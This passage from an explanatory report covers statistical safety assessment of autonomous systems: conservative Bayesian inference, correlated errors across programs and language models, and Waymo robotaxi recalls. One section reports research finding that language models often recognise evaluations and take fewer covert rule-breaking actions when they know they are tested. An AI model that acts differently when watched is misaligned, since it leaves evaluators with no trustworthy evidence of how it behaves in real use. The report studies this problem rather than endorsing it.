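In practice nobody knows how unsafe a system would be if it missed its safety target. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and colleagues have developed over many years, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can justify and assumes the least favourable case consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues apply it to driverless cars. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the least favourable case, the other 10 per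 cent of the probability falls on a death rate just above the target, because a car that barely misses the target is the hardest to tell from a good one. The odds in favour of the cars start at 9 to 1. Raising them to 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent confidence, takes about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the distance that the 3/n rule requires. The distance is shorter because of the assessor's prior confidence, so the result is only as sound as the reasons for that confidence.

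Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply the method to staged rollout. They replace the question of the long-run accident rate with a more modest one, whether the system will get through the next period without an accident. Let P be the prior probability that it has no dangerous defect at all, and let y be the chance that a defective system would have survived the use so far. If the developer wants to run the system for k times as long as it has already run, the chance of no accident is

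[P + (1−P) y^(k+1)] / [P + (1−P) y].

The conservative answer uses the value of y that gives the lowest chance of no accident. A very bad system (y near zero) would already have failed, and a nearly perfect one (y near one) will probably survive the next period as well, so the worst case lies in between. With P = 0.8 and k = 3, the worst case is y ≈ 0.61, which gives about a 90 per cent chance of no accident.

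Suppose a company is 80 per cent confident that its delivery robots have no dangerous defect, and it will accept a 10 per cent chance of an accident in each stage. It starts with ten robots for a month. If there is no accident, it can run 30 robot-months more, which it could spend on 30 robots for the second month. The fleet can then grow quickly as long as nothing goes wrong:

| Month | Robots running | Total robot-months at the end | Robot-months this supports next |
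|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 160 | 480 |
| 4 | 480 | 640 | 1,920 |

The 10 per cent risks do not simply add up from month to month, because if the robots have no defect, they never cause an accident of this kind. The risk over their whole lifetime is at most 20 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and a company eager to launch may not examine it closely. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software, though expensive and heavily checked, had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

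The method also assumes that accidents are independent. If only a citywide event can trigger a defect, extra robots add no evidence, as in the earlier rollout example. After four months without an accident, another accident-free month is still fairly likely, so the 10 per cent limit holds. But if the event comes in the fifth month, it could disable 1,920 robots at once. The method limits the chance of an accident in each stage but not its size, so a developer worried about common triggers needs a separate cap on fleet size.

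Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log counts failures without recording which kind they were, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be conservative.

### RAND's case for early release

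Waiting for better evidence also leads to more deaths if the new system is safer than what it replaces. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated this loss of life in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND, the American research organisation. They compared releasing driverless cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are nearly perfect. Their 500 scenarios varied factors such as how fast the cars improve and people adopt them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

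In one scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of driving after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80 per cent of driving in 30 years, saving 580,000 lives by the same year.

The simulation assumes that regulators know the cars are 10 per cent safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing this for deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, with the same confidence and chance of success as before. Americans drive that far in about six days, so a very wide release would settle the question quickly, but no test fleet could. Kalra acknowledges the problem, asking how anyone would know, before the cars were in wide use, that they had reached a given level of safety.

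RAND's argument also relies on the cars learning from the miles they drive. The model does not test this, because users supply the rate of improvement themselves. More driving probably helps, but the diminishing returns in Littlewood and Strigini's data suggest that the benefit shrinks as the common faults disappear. If a small fleet were enough to make the cars 90 per cent safer by 2035, much of the benefit of an early wide release would come from people getting used to the cars sooner.

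Shared failures are harder to include in the simulation, which estimates deaths from miles driven and a death rate per mile. This method gives the right average even when crashes are correlated, provided the rate includes rare large events, but a rate measured before the first such event leaves them out. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so cars that were 10 per cent safer and did all the driving would save roughly 3,700 lives a year. A faulty update that killed 37,000 people once a decade would cancel that gain. If the cars were 90 per cent safer, it would take nine times as many deaths to cancel the gain.

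Even a smaller disaster could turn the public against the cars. Kalra warns that such a backlash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life over time, and concludes that the right time for release is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The simulation makes a good case against demanding perfection, but a much weaker one for releasing cars at the 10 per cent mark, where the margin is thin and nobody can yet measure it.

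### Language models and tests they recognise

Testing a general-purpose language model is harder still, because nobody can list all the ways people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a product in its setting, whereas evaluations of AI models mostly examine what the model can do in general. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. Testing the robot alone would miss this difference.

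Even if the test questions resembled real use, a chatbot that passed 1,000 of them without a failure could still fail on up to 0.3 per cent of requests, at 95 per cent confidence. At 100 million requests a day, that would be up to 300,000 failures a day. OpenAI's evaluations missed real failures in its long-running model and in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how AI developers and researchers use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They argue that these cases present a model as safe because its developer could not find problems at the point of deployment. Aircraft makers test their products too, but they also rely on safety decisions made throughout design and development. The criticism fits the statistics, because if testing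 alone can support only modest claims, a developer needs other grounds for confidence. Those are hard to get from a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

Language models add a difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini did not have to consider, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. Given one of each at random, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule,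 when they are aware of being tested.

Test recognition undermines the 3/n rule, and more testing may not fix the problem. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100 of 1,000 clean tests are then evidence of how it behaves in use, so the bound on its failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The developer doesn't know which 100 they are, or even that there are 100. If the model recognises every test, a million clean results establish nothing about real use.

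Limited release under monitoring largely avoids this problem because the model is doing real work. But the first users are often the developer's own staff or selected partners, whose requests may differ a good deal from the public's.

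## Experiments on whether different programs and models make the same errors

Running different systems is one way to catch errors that identical copies share, but experiments since the 1980s, first on ordinary programs and lately on language models, have usually found that different systems don't fail independently. A robotaxi company could install a second driving program from another team and stop the car whenever the two disagree, and a hospital could put the same question to two companies' language models. If each system failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on the same input only once in a million.

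Engineers call the software version of this idea N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, every program runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Some designers already used simpler schemes in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the lights red.

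### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

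Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, their expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

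About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and other students checked only one of these. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested that ordinary testing may catch isolated slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that survive are disproportionately shared. A later theoretical paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examines the resulting trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse.

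The experiment used students and a single problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the result, since the student with the most real-time programming experience also made several of the shared mistakes. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how and where programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

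Still, a second program can be useful even if its failures aren't independent of the first's. By the 1986 figures, one program picked at random failed on about 702 inputs in a million, and two picked at random both failed on about 13. So the second program failed on only about one in 54 of the inputs that the first failed on, compared with about one in 1,900 if failures had been independent.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

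How can people work separately and still fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that requires no copying and no shared teacher. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. The average failure rate p is the average of θ over all inputs. On any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs the chance of a joint failure is

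E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Independence predicts p². The excess is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, one programmer in ten gets each hard input wrong, and no program fails on the other inputs. Each program then fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

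In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on 0.02 per cent of inputs on average, and no input makes more than one program in ten fail. A developer who assumed that programs fail independently would expect a majority vote among five programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would take 17. If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, adding programs makes the majority vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

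### The same experiment with coding agents

Coding agents, which are language models set up to write and run software with little supervision, make the experiment cheaper to repeat than it was with 27 human programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

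One mistake accounts for most of this. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models, and it caused joint failures on 419 inputs.

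Ron and colleagues then took every possible set of three programs and let each set vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, which they consider strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. These averages overstate the benefit, though, because one program failed 10,469 times and the other 47 average only about 173 failures. Voting deals well with an isolated bad program, because the other two outvote it, but it did little about the circle mistake. The voting results imply that about 18 of the 48 programs, or 38 per cent, contained that mistake. In about 31 per cent of the sets of three, at least two programs had it.

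None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed at all, so a developer who happened to choose Codex would have gained nothing from voting. (The specification is also decades old and public, so some models may have met discussions of it in training.)

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Most AI systems do not come with a specification and a reference program, so researchers usually compare language models on multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

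When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent at random. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

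Buying models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with agreement rising by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each added about seven points, somewhat more than accuracy did.

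Accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to remove that agreement. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, with these results:

| Result | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 640 |
| One right, one wrong | 200 | 320 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 | 13 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 40 | 27 |

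The models gave the same answer to 760 questions, or 76 per cent. Independent models would agree on about 65.3 per cent. Agreement beyond chance is the observed excess divided by the largest excess possible:

(0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.31.

Zero would mean the models agree no more than independent ones, and one would mean they always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a refined version of this formula that also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, the most accurate models will be among the worst backups for each other.

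Similarity also affects testing before release, because developers increasingly use one model to mark another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who relies on such a judge may get a favourable result partly because the judge makes the same mistakes as the model being tested.

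Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, almost everybody would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, and competent recruiters would also have rejected them, so the comparison with random ranking can overstate how many applicants were rejected because of shared errors.

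### How much of the agreement is only difficulty

The same problem affects the multiple-choice results, because two models with nothing in common except the questions could produce almost the same table. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 questions in the example are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets half of the other 400 wrong, independently of the other. Each model still gets 800 right, and both are wrong on 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100, as in the table. If 75 per cent of the wrong answers to each hard question are the same option, the models will also choose the same wrong answer in about 59 of those 100 cases.

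In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg (who also worked on the Kim study) and Raghavan (2026) re-analysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a method from educational testing. In this method, the chance of a right answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

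That doesn't prove the models are independent. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the method estimates it from how many models get it wrong. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard and the results don't show the blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, although those models probably have a lot in common. The correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that some real similarity remains among the Hugging Face models, which cluster by developer and model family instead of by subject, but they can't tell whether any remains for Helm.

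Much of this dispute matters little to a developer who wants a backup. Knight and Leveson argued that, in operation, it does not matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. Eckhardt and Lee explain joint failure entirely by the difficulty of the inputs, but adjusting the results for difficulty does not stop both systems from failing. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If two models fail together because they learned from the same data, a model trained on other data could help. If the question is hard for any model, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as a person or an extra sensor.

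### Predicting shared failures

A developer choosing several models would like to know which ones will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity using file compression, since two answers that compress much better together than separately have a lot of structure in common. After adjusting for length and the mix of characters, they checked whether models with less similar answers shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests.

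They did, but the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of about −0.22 once accuracy and similarity of meaning were held fixed. Groups of five models chosen for diversity by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This is about a tenth fewer errors, and the method takes little effort because it needs only the models' outputs. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because today's models offer little diversity.

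Two other studies from 2026 go beyond exam questions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and found that the remainders were correlated, more strongly for more capable models. As in the variance formula for fleets, correlated trades don't average out, so averaging over any number of such models could remove only about half of the variance in that remainder. The link to capability is tentative because the study tested only seven models.

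The researchers then simulated whole markets. When the agents had accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. When every agent read comments saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, a market of AI traders had five to seven times the pricing error of one with only random traders. This illustrates a common trigger well, but it is a poor test of diversity because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower value and each market used only one kind of model. It therefore can't show whether a mixture would have done better.

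In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three now rather old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work almost like a single forecaster. The correlation is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. A forecaster who always said 50 per cent and another who always said 40 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without having any reasoning in common. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

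### What a different system buys

Different systems fail together less often than exact copies, but much more often than independent ones would. How much using different systems helps depends on what happens when they disagree. Under a majority vote, if two of three programs make the same mistake, the system adopts it. In the Airbus and railway designs, a disagreement puts the system into a safer state, so the danger is that both programs fail in the same way. A robotaxi can often pull over when its two programs disagree, but stopping is less useful for a trading agent in a falling market, where it may lose money.

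Splitting a fleet evenly between two systems also limits the damage from a common trigger, because at most half the copies fail if only one system has the relevant defect. However, the developer has two sets of defects to find, and each repair reaches only half the fleet. When a defect is triggered independently in each copy, halving the number of copies that have it also doubles the average wait for the first failure.

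*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, points out that language models from different vendors may still have learned from the same public code. Mathematical proofs and analysis tools that follow fixed rules can provide a more independent backup than another language model, though only for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem also proposes measuring a checker's independence by comparing the share of flaws it misses among those the coding model introduces with the share it misses among those planted by others. If a reviewing model misses 30 per cent of the coding model's flaws but 10 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is three, and a ratio of one would mean independence. This ratio seems more useful to a developer than a general similarity score, because it measures the failure that the check is supposed to prevent.

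Multiple-choice tests give only a rough idea of what would happen in use. Every model gets the same question, so the tests cannot show how often different systems would meet the same trigger at the same time. They also count all wrong answers equally, harmful or not, and omit deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks that work on several models. Agents that use tools and pass messages to each other are even harder to assess this way, because one model's output becomes another's input and a common bias can build up. Tieman and Markou leave such systems to future work.

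The tests also have too few questions to find rare joint failures. Knight and Leveson needed a million inputs to measure joint failures in their programs, while HELM has about 14,000 questions. By the 3/n rule, two models that never failed together on that many questions could still fail together on as many as one in about 4,700 similar requests.

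## Robotaxi fleets: recalls, repairs that fell short and mass stoppages

Robotaxis provide better evidence about shared failures in real use than exam questions do. A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, including the number of vehicles affected and the dates of the main events. Waymo filed at least six such reports on its driving software between May 2025 and November 2026. Readers can use them to estimate how often a defect caused failures and how long the company took to respond, and to judge whether the repair worked. However, Waymo writes the reports itself and decides which events to describe.

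### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road.

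The feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases, so the defect came from combining it with the new predictions. Testing either part alone would probably not have revealed it.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Its monitoring caught the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, dated 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

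The response time was therefore 56 days: 38 for the committee to reach its decision, six to prepare the repair and 12 to send it to the whole fleet. Waymo released the repair gradually, and cars still waiting for it kept the defect. The last citation dates from this rollout.

A rough failure rate follows from these dates. If the fleet had the defect from 15 September, and the cars received the repair at an even pace between 5 and 17 November, they ran with it for about 175,000 vehicle-days. The citation rate is then

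12 / 175,000 ≈ 0.00007 per vehicle per day.

At that rate, a single car would receive one citation in about 40 years, while the fleet received one about every five days. With only 12 citations, chance alone leaves the rate uncertain by nearly a factor of two in either direction.

The true failure rate must be higher than the citation rate. The 22 September event led to no citation, and a citation generally requires an officer or a camera to catch the car. The vehicle-days also include weekends, when school buses hardly run, so the rate on school days was about 1.4 times as high. If one failure in ten led to a citation, each car failed about once every four years and the fleet failed about twice a day.

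These figures may also help explain why there was no warning in the weeks before the broad deployment. If 300 cars had run the new release from 20 August to mid-September, the chance of at least one citation would have been about 40 per cent. At ten failures per citation, those cars would have passed about five buses illegally. But people are unlikely to notice a failure that causes no collision or complaint unless they are already looking for it.

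### Incidents after the repair

Incidents continued after the repair. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was on every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

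Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

Without the total, it is unclear how much the repair helped, even if "most" incidents came after it. The defective release was in broad use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query, or about nine months without the summer holidays. If the repair had cut the failure rate by three quarters, slightly more than half of all incidents could still have come after it. The count therefore shows that cars kept passing school buses, but not that the repair achieved nothing. Waymo's reply is similarly inconclusive, because citations miss many failures and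 schools were closed for part of the period since March.

At least one of the Austin incidents seems to have had a different cause. A car stopped behind a school bus, got help from a human operator in Michigan and then drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Software that is better at recognising when to wait may not prevent this if an operator can tell the car to go. In its query, NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate, and it can then demand a new or wider recall.

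### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026 its cars began driving into freeway construction zones. One drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more drove past such signs on 19 April. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving until it put measures in place to give the cars better information about closures.

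Despite those measures, on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The following day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It named two causes. The software either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. As with the school buses, part of the problem was that a rule for one kind of danger overrode a more important rule.

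Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down when they might already be in one. Waymo also arranged for staff to give more remote help to cars that entered a construction zone by mistake.

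Five of the six Phoenix events happened on a single day, and all seven Bay Area events also fell on a single day. Every car that takes a road meets the same work zone, much as two cars met the same towed pickup in 2023, so the 13 events may have had only about three triggers. Waymo's response on 19 May was quick compared with the school-bus recall, but it came too late for the other six cars.

The published accounts describe no closed-lane events for the rest of the summer. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. The next day a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety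 Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The 11 closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide about a week after the ban. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet, while still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

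It is not clear whether the autumn defect is the one Waymo repaired in June. In both May and November, cars drove past cones into closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the autumn problem, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, that resembles one of the causes Waymo gave in June. But the June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, and the autumn events also involved the sixth. The June repair may have failed, it may have covered only some kinds of closure, or a later release may have undone it.

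The quiet summer was weaker evidence than three months of driving by thousands of cars might suggest. Three trigger days in the six months after public freeway rides began is about one every 60 days. If the June repair had achieved nothing, the fleet would still have had about a 20 per cent chance of getting from 25 June to 1 October without another. (This is a rough figure, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and referred to other events without describing them.)

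### Restricting cars before repairing them

Waymo's response to a flood was much faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed but kept driving. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. These restrictions became the interim remedy in its May recall.

A developer can restrict use quickly because it only has to know where the copies fail, whereas to repair them it has to find out why. An older recall shows how long a repair can take when the company leaves the cars in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between Waymo's cars and chains, gates or similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo improved the software in steps until every car had a release that "significantly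 reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

| Failure | Cars recalled | First known event | Limits on driving | Repair on every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting chains and gates | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | None listed | 26 December 2024 |
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025, but incidents continued |
| Entering freeway work zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | April 2026, and again on 19 May | 29 June 2026 |
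| Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | In development in May 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | November 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 |

Keeping cars off freeways reduces rides and also prevents the company from gathering evidence there about whether a new version handles closed lanes. The company then has to rely more on test tracks and simulation, or return a few cars to the freeway under close watch. A restriction can also be too narrow. Waymo lifted the one it imposed after the Phoenix events once it had measures against closures in place, and the Bay Area events followed.

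A longer restriction would have disrupted service fairly little in the school-bus case. School buses run at known hours, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from them for part of each school day while engineers looked for the cause. Waymo reported no such step in its filing. If it had done this from 30 October, when the safety committee decided on the repair, it could have avoided most of the failures during the 18 days it then took to install the repair on every car.

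### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a request for staff to confirm that the car may proceed. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that cars waiting for answers on crowded streets added to the jams. It eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

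Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. A simple queueing model shows why those outages might have given no warning. Suppose staff can answer five requests a minute on average, and let a be the number that arrive each minute, at random times. The average wait for an answer is then

1 / (5 − a) minutes,

as long as a is below five. If one request arrives each minute, cars wait 15 seconds. If 4.5 arrive, they wait two minutes. Above five, the queue never settles: at 5.5 requests a minute, another 30 cars are waiting after each hour. An outage a fifth as large would produce 1.1 requests a minute and waits of about 15 seconds, which would give the company no reason to worry.

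Real queues of this kind can be worse than the formula predicts, because one stopped car may block another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Before Waymo published its account, Smith also speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have.

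A single car that asks a person when in doubt and waits for the answer is behaving cautiously. The same behaviour becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars ask at once and one group of staff has to answer them all. This can happen without a fault in any car's driving software, so testing one car at a dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

Years of ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem either. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver before the blackout, but those miles included few large blackouts, perhaps none. If a blackout that large happens about once every five years, a year of service has an 18 per cent chance of including one, however many miles the fleet drives. A fleet of a hundred cars would also have sent far fewer requests in the same blackout, so even a large outage in Waymo's early years might have passed without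 trouble. Waymo now says it is adjusting the procedure to its current scale and giving cars more information about outages.

Engineers could have found the weakness before the blackout by estimating how many requests a citywide power cut would produce and comparing that with the number of staff, or by having the cars send simulated requests. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and points out that a US government advisory committee had recommended emergency plans of this sort in late 2024. Validate-first could therefore have worked well here with little effort, provided somebody had thought to test for a blackout.

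A large blackout also creates several difficult situations at once. When traffic lights fail, police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 concerned how its cars handle this. A car had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November. Few cars normally meet an officer directing traffic on any given day, so such failures would be spread out, but in a blackout many cars could meet one within the same hour.

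The main harm to the city was the time its emergency services lost. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) quotes her as saying that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo had 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, and some of them got in the way of emergency vehicles.

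### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

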